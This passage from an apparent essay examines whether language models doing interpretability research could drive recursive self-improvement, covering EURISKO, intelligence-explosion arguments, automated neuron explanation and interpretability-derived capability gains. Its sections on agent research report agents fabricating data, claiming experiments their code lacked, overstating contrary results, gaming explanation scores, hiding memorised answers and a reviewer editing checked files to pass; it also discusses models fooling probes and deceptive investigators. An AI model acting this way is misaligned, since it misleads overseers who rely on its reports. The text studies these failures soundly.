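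Fan and colleagues also compare the model to an injured animal that recovers, and to a physician who falls ill and treats themself, when describing an experiment in which the model repaired a damaged copy of its network. An injured animal has to heal with the body that is injured, but in the experiment the undamaged model edited a faulty copy. A healthy doctor treating an ill twin would be a closer match.

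The forum post *Let’s reimplement EURISKO!* discusses a program that went further than Turing's example. Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO in the early 1980s, and it reportedly became champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. The post quotes Yudkowsky, who called it perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. LessWrong contributors also count it among the first recursively self-improving systems.

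EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". It also had heuristics for proposing and changing heuristics, and it could apply these to themselves. For example, it changed the rule about extreme cases into one about cases close to the extremes.

In *EURISKO*, Lenat explained that he built the program because of the limits of his earlier one, AM. AM explored mathematics using a stock of heuristics, but when it opened up a new field, it failed to discover the powerful new heuristics that the field required. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as a field too. Lenat reported that this was much harder than he had first realised, and that he had only just begun to have some success.

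EURISKO's changes to itself never led to a takeoff. Its most impressive results came in the wargame, where it had the complete rules and could test a fleet design by playing it. Testing a new heuristic for inventing heuristics takes much longer, because the benefit may appear only after many further discoveries. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Other self-improving programs of the period also stalled, often enough that some researchers spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy".

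EURISKO bears directly on RicG's argument because its rules were already readable code, the form RicG's model would first have to be converted into. Lenat had also put much of his effort into a language in which the rules could change themselves without constantly breaking. EURISKO needed no interpretability, yet its improvements dwindled. Converting a network to code would therefore not be enough to sustain a self-improving loop.

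However, EURISKO knew almost nothing about the world. According to LessWrong's page on the program, Lenat began his next project, Cyc, to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. Current language models already have a great deal of general knowledge, so EURISKO's failure is weak evidence about them. It does suggest checking whether each round of changes makes the next useful change easier or harder to find.

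### Good's explosion and Fermi's pile

The statistician I. J. Good made the general argument in 1965, and most later writers start from it. As Yudkowsky restates it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the machines far exceeded human intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Good's work among the early discussions of an "intelligence explosion", in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than all of humanity.

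Good's thesis is more a bare outline of the loop than a comparison, and it covers better chips and training methods as well as interpretability. But it doesn't specify how much smarter each version is than the last. If the first new version gained 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, every version would be smarter than the one before and could build a smarter one, yet the total gain would never exceed 20 points. This is why Yudkowsky identified the return on reinvested intelligence as the central issue. *New report*, the post that announced his paper, phrases the question as whether the process will "die out or blow up".

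Yudkowsky compares a process that can either die out or sustain itself to the first nuclear reactor. The comparison appears in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 post in his debate with Hanson over AI takeoff, which the two later published as a book. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. RicG's list of assumptions also uses this letter, with "k>1" meaning self-improvement that sustains itself.

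One split atom leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is finite:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

When *k* is 0.5, the chain ends after an average of 2 splits, and when *k* is 0.9994, after about 1,667. When *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the reaction grows until something stops it.

Fermi calculated that the pile's *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, his team withdrew the last control rod in stages. At each stage the radiation rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep rising. It did, with *k* at 1.0006 and the intensity doubling every two minutes. If *k* had been only about a tenth of a percent lower, at 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again.

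In the AI version, improvements take the place of neutrons, and *k* is the number of further improvements each one leads to. If the comparison holds, a slightly better investigator model could turn a loop that fades into one that keeps going. In the nuclear case, the radiation rose at every stage, even while *k* was below 1. A company whose models speed up its research could likewise be below the threshold, so faster progress alone doesn't show that its loop can sustain itself.

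A process can also pass the threshold and still grow slowly. At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because each round took roughly a tenth of a second. If each round were a month-long research project, doubling would take 96 years.

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact and gave the main reason, which is that neutrons are alike but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore didn't expect growth at a smooth, calculable rate, though he thought one could still ask, from a broad enough view, what the average *k* was.

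One reader objected that the Fermi story better suited the side of Yudkowsky's opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, because Fermi trusted his precise theory while Yudkowsky was telling Hanson not to trust his own. Another reader replied that Hanson's theory was far less precise than Fermi's, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that quantified his own prediction.

The reactor is still the most useful of these comparisons, because it depends on a quantity that researchers could try to estimate once they agree on what counts as one improvement. The steel bones comparison also leads to something researchers can measure, which is how well a program performs compared with the network it would replace. EURISKO gives no number, but it is a real case in which a program could edit readable rules and still ran out of useful changes. Genetic engineering describes a single edit well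 enough, but as arguments about a loop, it, the runaway train and the physician who treats themself only evoke a feeling.

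## How well do language models do interpretability research?

Language models have been writing explanations of other neural networks in bulk since 2023. The first link requires determining which explanations are true, and this has proved harder than writing them.

### GPT-4 explains 307,200 neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion weights. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which goes like this for each neuron:

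1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and pick out the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation next to each token. GPT-4 writes a short explanation, such as "years".
3. Give only the explanation to GPT-4 in a separate run, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

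In an invented example, a neuron responds to the year 2000, and its activations on the four tokens "opened in 2000 and" are 0, 0, 8 and 0. If GPT-4 predicts 0, 2, 9 and 1, the correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.98. A perfect match would give 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations would give about 0.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, but that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

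Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores rose slowly as the model writing the explanations became more capable, but fell sharply as the network being explained got larger. A frontier model studying a copy of itself would be both a very capable investigator and a very large subject, so the two trends would affect its scores in opposite directions. We can't tell from these results which effect would be larger.

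### A high score for a wrong explanation

Suppose GPT-4 explains the neuron above as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001", when it doesn't respond to 2001. The scoring used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. The mistake would almost always go unnoticed, and the explanation could get a perfect score.

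In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 best-explained neurons. They generated sentences containing words that each explanation covered, and on average the neuron responded to only 64% of those words. The explanations covered only half of what the neurons responded to. For example, one neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

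Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used these neurons in the way the explanations suggested. For a neuron labeled "years", the prompt might be "The year after 2023 is". If the network uses this neuron to identify the year in the prompt, then copying in the neuron's activation from a prompt about a different year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the network used the neurons this way. A neuron can be active whenever a year appears even if the network doesn't use it to work out the next year, and editing such a neuron would not change the network's answers about years.

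OpenAI had acknowledged this gap. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, but the explanation would be the same either way.

Since then, labelling has become very cheap, and it has mostly shifted from single neurons to features found by sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

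### Does it help to let the model experiment?

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that tests its guesses on new examples. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, and studies other networks that process images. It writes Python programs that find the photos a neuron responds to most strongly, generate or edit other pictures, and measure the neuron's response to them. To find out whether a neuron responds to bow ties or to whoever is wearing one, MAIA can generate pictures of a pet and a child, each in a bow tie.

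The researchers had MAIA describe 100 neurons in each of three networks, and human experts described a quarter of them with the same tools. GPT-4 then turned each description into prompts for new images that should or shouldn't activate the neuron. MAIA's descriptions predicted the neurons' responses to these images better than those from a one-step labelling program, and often about as well as the experts' descriptions. The team also built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, such as one that responds to a dog only if the picture also contains a leash. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations of the artificial neurons to those written by people.

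This is good evidence that a model can do useful experiments on single neurons. But MAIA still needed people to steer it, because it tended to seek confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from too few images. It was also unreliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that in a rerun with a newer model, the first attempt produced no description for roughly 10 of 100 neurons in one network and 20 of 100 in another. The rerun cost about $65 for the first network and $116 for the second.

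*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, using two loops. The first searches for features that are more active on one group of prompts than on others, such as prompts in Spanish. The second explains a feature. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, measures how strongly the feature activates on each, and revises the explanation up to four times.

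In one case, a single-pass explanation described a feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent concluded that the feature responds to informal French in discussions of these topics.

The overall win rates don't show that revising an explanation helps on average, though some revisions are clearly real improvements. The system ranks the original explanation and its revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the investigator, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64% with the weaker GPT-4o mini. But each original competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first more often than the 20% expected by chance.

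In a more demanding test, the search loop tried to find four neurons that other researchers had spent about a day finding by hand in a network trained on Python code. It found two in under two minutes. It missed one of the others because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and the loop was looking for differences between the two. However, people had chosen which groups of prompts to compare, and that choice already contained a good part of the answer.

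Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an experimenting agent with standard labelling and with people. They had found that 38% of 50 explanations from EleutherAI's program Delphi were faulty, and built the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, to avoid those faults. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human interpretability researchers, who had a full set of tools for testing and strengthening features, averaged 67.6%.

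One feature shows how a careful person's explanation could score lower than Delphi's. A human expert wrote that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". A language model that used this explanation to pick out the activating sentences scored 59%. With Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", it scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest activations often look tidy, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, are much messier. An explanation that covers the messy cases needs qualifications, which make it harder for a model to apply. The study is small, and the claim that the human explanations were better rests on the researchers' own criteria. Still, an explanation that leaves out "to date" shouldn't score almost 40 points higher than one that includes it.

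The agent could see its scores while it worked, and it adapted to them. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement. It rarely tried strengthening a feature to see what the model would write, because doing so didn't raise the score. That test would have exposed one of Delphi's two most common faults. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

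This agent costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so running it on EleutherAI's 1.5 million features would cost about $600,000 to $2.6 million. That is a lot to pay for explanations that score no better, unless they are better in some way the score doesn't measure.

### Agreement with the experts can mislead

Instead of using such scores, researchers can compare a model's explanations with those of people who have studied the same network. Haklay and colleagues did this for six published circuits. For each component, GPT-5 judged which of the roles described by the original researchers best matched Claude's explanation. Both the agent and the single-pass pipeline did fairly well. But one circuit had only two roles and two others had three, so random matching would be right half the time on the first and a third of the time on the other two.

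Claude could also have remembered the answers. When the researchers asked what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, Claude listed the individual heads and their functions without running any experiments. It hadn't mentioned this knowledge during the analysis, and it usually described the heads in different words from the published ones, so a reader of the transcripts would probably have taken its explanations for new discoveries.

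To test whether the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled copies before giving them to Claude. Claude's explanations hardly got worse until the shuffled part exceeded 70%, and then got much worse, so Claude did rely on the results to some extent. Its success at moderate noise levels could come from memory or from a pattern still visible through the noise.

The expert answers weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, as attending to the previous token. Claude's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Grading against the published label would have lowered Claude's score for what may have been the better observation. This finding is small, but it is closer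 to what the first link requires than a correct description of the name movers is.

They also tried a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. A good grouping should therefore put interchangeable heads together and score closer to 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the Mary-and-John circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On a circuit of 64 heads in the much larger LLaMA-7B, the experts scored 0.17 and the agent −0.13. On all five circuits tested this way, the agent's average was above random and below the experts, though close to the experts on two. The test measures only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still describe their jobs wrongly.

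### Reports that don't match the code

In all the circuit comparisons, people had already found the circuit, and the agent only had to explain its parts. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) looked at whole research projects in *The Story is Not the Science*. They collected 30 projects: ten in which an agent repeated published work, ten in which an agent investigated an open question, and ten by people. They then built an agent, MechEvalAgent, to read each report, rerun the code and check whether the results supported the claims.

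More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on whether the work could be reproduced, and 80% failed at least one on whether it was coherent. These figures include the human projects, and a single fault in any of three evaluation runs was enough for a project to fail, so they don't mean that 90% of the conclusions were wrong. One published human project, for example, lacked the code for two of its experiments.

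Some of the agents' faults were much more serious. One agent repeated the work on the Mary-and-John circuit. The original circuit had kept 87% of the full network's logit difference, but the agent's version kept −4.2%, which means that it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model remembered the published conclusion and repeated it regardless of its own results.

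Another agent measured its circuit on the first 20 examples without disclosing this. In a third project, removing the supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts of the network. Chenhao Tan, one of the researchers, writes in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that some agents reported ablation studies, in which a researcher switches off parts of a network, although their code contained none. Tan also describes an agent whose "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list.

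Goodfire describes similar problems in its daily work. Agents that couldn't access a dataset sometimes made up data. They also described a mediocre score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and mistook 100% accuracy caused by a bug for a breakthrough. This account is based on the company's experience rather than a controlled study, but Goodfire recommends these tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

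The agents were still useful. Goodfire gave one the very open-ended task of finding interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It found a feature for a type of RNA that Goodfire's researchers and their collaborators had also found and published. In another trial, an agent found a pattern in the weights of an image model that researchers could use to remove some unwanted memorisation. Goodfire also thinks the agents' broad knowledge helps, since an agent will immediately recognise TAA, TAG and TGA as the sequences that end a gene's instructions, and a machine-learning specialist might not.

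### Why running experiments is easier than judging them

Bai and colleagues often saw agents use error messages to correct their code. An agent would get the shape of a table of activations wrong, inspect the table and fix the mistake in the next step. But a wrong conclusion doesn't produce an error message. The code that produced the −4.2% circuit, for example, ran to the end and printed a number.

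Goodfire makes the same contrast between software and research. A programmer can write tests that a finished program must pass, but a researcher has to judge when to give up on an idea, when to accept that there is no effect, and when a result looks too good to be true. Models have also had far less chance to learn to make these judgments, because there is much more public code to train on than records of well-run experiments.

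Agents can produce results much faster than people can check them. In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check each project. At that rate, a full-time reviewer working 40 hours a week could check about 18 projects. Tan said in November 2025 that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them, and Goodfire says much the same.

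Companies could also use models as reviewers. MechEvalAgent usually reviewed an agent's project in under half an hour, and found 67 of the 87 faults that human experts had found. It also reported 51 faults that the experts had not. If all of those are genuine, the experts found 63% of the 138 known faults and MechEvalAgent found 86%. Its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average when it could read only the documents, or could read the code but not run it.

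A reviewing model can have the same faults as the model it reviews. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. Using a different model as the reviewer helps somewhat. In one example from Goodfire, GPT-5 spotted an error in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4. An investigator model that its developers can't trust could also deliberately mislead them with explanations that score well but leave out what matters.

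Most of these investigators date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are considerably stronger, including GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly repaired small networks. Better models will probably invent less data and misread fewer bugs, but their work may not be easier to check, because the mistakes they still make are likely to be plausible. New benchmarks such as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) will help only if their scores reward true explanations more reliably than Delphi's do.

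In a self-improving loop, more experiments therefore won't bring proportionally more knowledge. If people check every finding, the loop can't run faster than they can check. If nobody checks, later experiments will build on false findings, and a company may not notice for a long time.

A loop could partly avoid the problem by evaluating changes to a network instead of explanations of it. The investigator proposes a change, a program tests the changed network, and the loop keeps the change if the network does better. An explanation is then useful only if it suggests a good change, whether or not the explanation is true.

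That works for abilities with a reliable test, such as arithmetic. With an unreliable test, the loop would collect whatever scores highest, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's script did. The third link needs models that get better at interpretability research itself, and nobody has a reliable test for that yet.

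## Has understanding a model's internals made models more capable?

People have studied the internals of language models for years, mostly by hand, so we can test the second link against past work. Several papers that describe a better network credit an interpretability finding. The finding shaped the design in some cases, but in others it is only mentioned in the introduction.

### Induction heads and the design of H3

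An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Vane" and "Inspector" appears again, the head makes "Vane" more likely to come next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position, so the position of "Vane" carries the information that it followed "Inspector". At the second "Inspector", the induction head attends to that position and copies "Vane". Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this kind of copying accounts for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from the text in front of it.

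Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this idea to work out why a cheaper kind of network was worse at language. Most language models, GPT-2 included, are transformers, in which attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Twice as much text therefore takes about four times as much attention work. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token:

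new summary = A × old summary + B × new token

Training sets the matrices A and B. A state-space model's computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but state-space models of the time predicted text noticeably worse than transformers.

Fu and colleagues gave small two-layer networks two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special symbol appears once in a string of letters and again at the end, and the network must recall which letter followed it the first time. In associative recall, the network gets pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2". A network with attention scored 100% on both. One state-space design, S4D, scored 35.6% on induction and 86.0% on associative recall, and another, Gated State Spaces (GSS), scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Guessing would score 5% and 25%.

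The researchers concluded that these designs lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens from different parts of the text. Their new layer, H3, adds both. It computes three versions of its input, called Q, K and V, and combines them like this:

output = Q × long(short(K) × V)

Here "short" is a state-space model that holds the last few tokens, and "long" is one that can hold information for the whole text. In the example above, the layer can find the partner of "a" in three steps:

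1. When the network reads "2", the short memory shows that the previous token was "a". The inner multiplication lets "2" through to the long memory.
2. The numbers 4, 3 and 1 follow other letters, so the multiplication blocks them.
3. When "a" returns at the end, the outer multiplication lets the stored "2" out.

The short memory does roughly the job of the previous-token head, and the outer multiplication does roughly the job of the induction head. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. The team then trained networks of about 125 million weights on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

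| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 alone closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between GSS and the transformer, so the diagnosis from the artificial tasks also applied to real language. But the network that beat the transformer included two attention layers, and GSS did almost as well as H3 when it had them too. The attention layers presumably supplied the recall that GSS lacked. A designer who knew nothing about induction heads could therefore have got most of the benefit by combining GSS with attention layers.

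The mixed H3 network also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size. That speed comes from the fixed-size summary, which state-space models already had.

It's also unclear how much the tests owed to interpretability. Associative recall came from a 2016 paper on an older kind of network, before transformers existed. The tests compare only answers, so nobody had to look inside a state-space model to run them. But the work on induction heads gave Fu and colleagues a reason, apparently an important one, to believe that such simple tasks mattered for real language. Shovelain and McKernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, quote an earlier post reporting that two capability papers cited the induction-head work as a core motivation, and that the researchers confirmed this.

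*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap to attention. According to the survey, the main limitation left in this family was the fixed update rule, which treats every token alike. Later designs removed this limitation by letting the rule depend on the input. The survey also lists H3's fast GPU code, which was unrelated to induction heads, as a direct predecessor of later software.

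### Why the first token matters

The second case began when engineers tried to limit the memory that language models use in long conversations. As a model generates text, it saves intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and these results eventually fill the memory. When engineers kept only the most recent results, the model's predictions became much worse as soon as it discarded the saved results for the first few tokens.

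*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) examined attention maps from all layers and heads of Meta's Llama 2. These maps show how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. Many heads put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. The paper called these initial tokens attention sinks.

This happens because an attention head turns its scores into shares that must add up to 100%, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Every later position can attend to the first tokens, which makes them a convenient place to put unneeded attention. If one such token has a weight of 90 and ten irrelevant tokens have a weight of 1 each, every irrelevant token gets 1% of the attention. Deleting the first token raises each of those shares to 10%, so the head copies ten times as much irrelevant information.

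The fix, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, for example the first 4 and the latest 2,044. This restored perplexity to about its earlier level. According to *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews the method, perplexity then stays stable over texts of any length. The method discards everything between the first tokens and the recent ones, regardless of content, so it doesn't extend the model's memory. It lets an existing model keep running without breaking down, but it doesn't make the model better at any task it could already do.

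An engineer might have found the same fix without an attention map, because the fault appeared exactly when the first tokens disappeared and putting them back was an obvious thing to try. The explanation is more valuable if it also suggests how to build a network that doesn't need an attention sink.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a network. After a head gathers information, a gate multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current token. When these numbers are near zero, the head adds almost nothing, so it no longer needs somewhere to put unneeded attention. Models with this gate had no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, and gates of this general kind consistently improved performance. But the improvement seems to have come from trial and error. The researchers compared many positions and types of gate, then looked inside the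 models to help explain why some worked better. They attribute the gains partly to sparsity, meaning gate values mostly near zero, and partly to an extra non-linear step that lets the layer compute more kinds of function.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, gives interpretability more credit, arguing that sustained study of attention sinks and of unusually large activations has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". It grants that much of this work was ad hoc analysis mixed with intuition, but still counts it as interpretability. Under that definition, there are more cases for the second link. Those cases give less support to RicG's scenario, however, because Xiao and colleagues only needed to see where the attention went, not to extract an algorithm from the network.

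### Rewarding a model with readings from its own activations

Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, depends more directly on internal signals. It uses probes, small classifiers trained to read one property from a network's activations. Earlier research had found that a model's activations can contain information that is missing from its output, so a probe might detect a doubtful claim even when the output sounds confident.

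Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with about 12 billion weights:

1. Gemma writes long answers to factual questions. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, marks which claims are false.
2. The researchers train probes to predict these marks from Gemma's activations.
3. When a probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolves the error.
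4. Those estimates become the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Only 10 points of that came from Gemma making fewer false claims after training. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. Gemma with the probes and inserted corrections, but without the extra training, already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

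So most of the gain disappears if a company copies the trained weights but leaves out the probes. The trained model didn't achieve its 10% improvement by saying less, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. The gain was specific to accuracy in long factual answers, as scores on standard tests barely changed. For example, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and the score on a set of school maths problems rose from 72.3 to 73.0.

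The researchers could have managed without interpretability, because Gemini, which had supplied the labels, could also have graded every correction. They estimate that grading with Gemini would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, compared with $3,818 for the probes. By that estimate, interpretability made a known method about 90 times cheaper. Companies normally cut such costs by training a second language model to imitate the grader, but Prasad and colleagues argue that a model trained to maximize such a reward can more easily find and exploit its weaknesses.

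Another comparison tests what the activations add. The researchers took 256 candidate corrections per hallucination from the original Gemma and chose the best in two ways, once with the probes and once by asking Gemma to grade them from 1 to 10. Corrections chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Both methods used the same candidates and relied on Gemma's own network, but its activations provided a better ranking than its written grades. The probes also had the benefit of Gemini's labels, so part of the gap may not come from reading the activations. Still, this is better evidence for the second link than H3 or attention sinks provide.

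A known danger of training against a probe is that the model may learn to fool the probe instead of becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath defend the approach. According to the host's summary, they also accept that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. The interview also covers a Goodfire project in which removing weights used for memorising facts improved a model on some reasoning tasks. This changes the model more directly than training with probes does.

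Making fewer false claims could also help an investigator model, since agents sometimes make up data. But Prasad and colleagues measured factual answers about subjects such as history and biology, and answering such questions is quite different from reporting an experiment honestly.

### The much longer list of work with no known effect

These cases stand out partly because there are so few. The explanations of GPT-2's neurons and the circuit for Mary and John led to much more interpretability research, but apparently to no better language model. Sharkey and colleagues list ways in which understanding might improve models, such as skipping unnecessary computation or choosing better training data, but they also observe that developers don't need to understand a network's mechanisms to make it capable. The methods they review for removing unwanted knowledge by changing activations were not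 yet competitive with other methods, even though the task seems well suited to interpretability.

Shovelain and McKernon cite a different success, DeepMind's Chinchilla. DeepMind worked out how a model's size should grow with the available computing power, then used the result to train a model that outperformed its competitors. This important discovery came from training many models and comparing their errors, not from studying circuits, features or activations. It therefore better supports the view that progress comes from scale and from measuring models from the outside.

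That view has a long history in AI. Researchers often cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods with human insight built in. H3 could plausibly be overtaken in this way, because its designers built one particular skill into the layer by hand. Some human-designed structures are exceptions, including attention. A commenter on Soares (2023), *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from the same laboratory, and attributed most other advances to scale and to people tinkering with designs.

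The same comment gives a reason this could change. As training runs become more expensive, researchers will be unable to afford to try many designs at full size, and may turn to interpretability for better guesses about which will work. Cheap AI labour could also encourage this if computing power remains scarce. But tinkering on small models is cheap too, so interpretability would have to be more useful than that as well.

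Published work could understate or overstate how much interpretability has improved models' capabilities. A company that used an interpretability finding to improve its best model would have little reason to publish it. Researchers can also credit an elegant theory for a design they would have tried anyway, and papers rarely show what would have happened without the theory.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

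Soares, who has long supported interpretability research, argued in 2023 that some of it should eventually become private. He didn't think researchers were close to findings that would significantly improve AI, and he thought keeping results secret would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make them safe, they would come across serious improvements in capability first. He thought they should then share their work only with people who had promised not to use it to advance the frontier. He also considered it much more urgent to stop publishing direct work on capabilities.

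Other critics want caution sooner. Some argue that a laboratory that does only interpretability and keeps its results secret can't help anyone else make AI safer, but if it shares them with the leading AI companies, those companies can use them to build stronger models. Commercial pressure gives the companies more reason to do that than to accept closer oversight. On this view, understanding a model's thinking better is dangerous without a reliable way to change that thinking. The argument assumes that this knowledge is easier to use for making models stronger than for making them safer, which the evidence so far neither confirms nor rules out.

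Shovelain and McKernon think it is safer to study what an AI values than how it plans, because knowledge of its planning could help someone improve the AI. They also think explanations meant for people are much safer than explanations meant for an AI, which might use them to improve itself. They expect Nanda's analysis of addition modulo 113 to have little direct effect on capability. Their distinction between human and AI readers is hard to maintain now that language models run the experiments and read the results.

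Supporters of open publication reply that secrecy would do more harm than its advocates admit. One commenter on Soares's post compares interpretability to cars and software libraries, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if, after five years, everyone could easily inspect their models. Some interpretability researchers add that the field is still far from anything dangerous and benefits greatly from open academic work.

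A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argues that interpretability doesn't call for special caution. In the commenter's view, researchers who strongly suspect that a particular result would advance capabilities should perhaps withhold it, as physicists withheld work on nuclear fission, but this is true in any field. A general worry that understanding might turn out to be useful isn't enough to justify withholding research.

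If interpretability is too weak to improve models, it may also be too weak to make them safe. Supporters who cite the field's poor practical record to dismiss the danger therefore weaken their own case for its safety benefits, and critics who cite that record against the safety benefits weaken their case that the field is dangerous. Goodfire's result is hard to count for either side, because a model that makes fewer false claims is both safer and more useful.

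The two sides would look for different evidence. For Soares, a finding that could significantly advance the best models would be a reason to stop publishing. Papers like H3 would count for less if their gains shrink in larger models or if simpler designs match them. The stricter critics would be reassured if companies adopted interpretability methods that made their main models safer even at some loss of ability, or changed course because of what they learned from such methods. Those who want open publication would need to see a specific way a finding could lead to a dangerous gain in ability. Examples of published tools catching faults that ordinary testing missed would strengthen their case.

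A controlled comparison would answer this question better than another list of interpretability papers credited with improving models. Two teams would get the same model, computing power and time to improve it, but only one could study its internals. Goodfire's test of probes against Gemma's written grades comes closest to this, though it compares ways of choosing a correction rather than ways of building a better model.

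## Can a language model improve a network by editing its weights, including its own?

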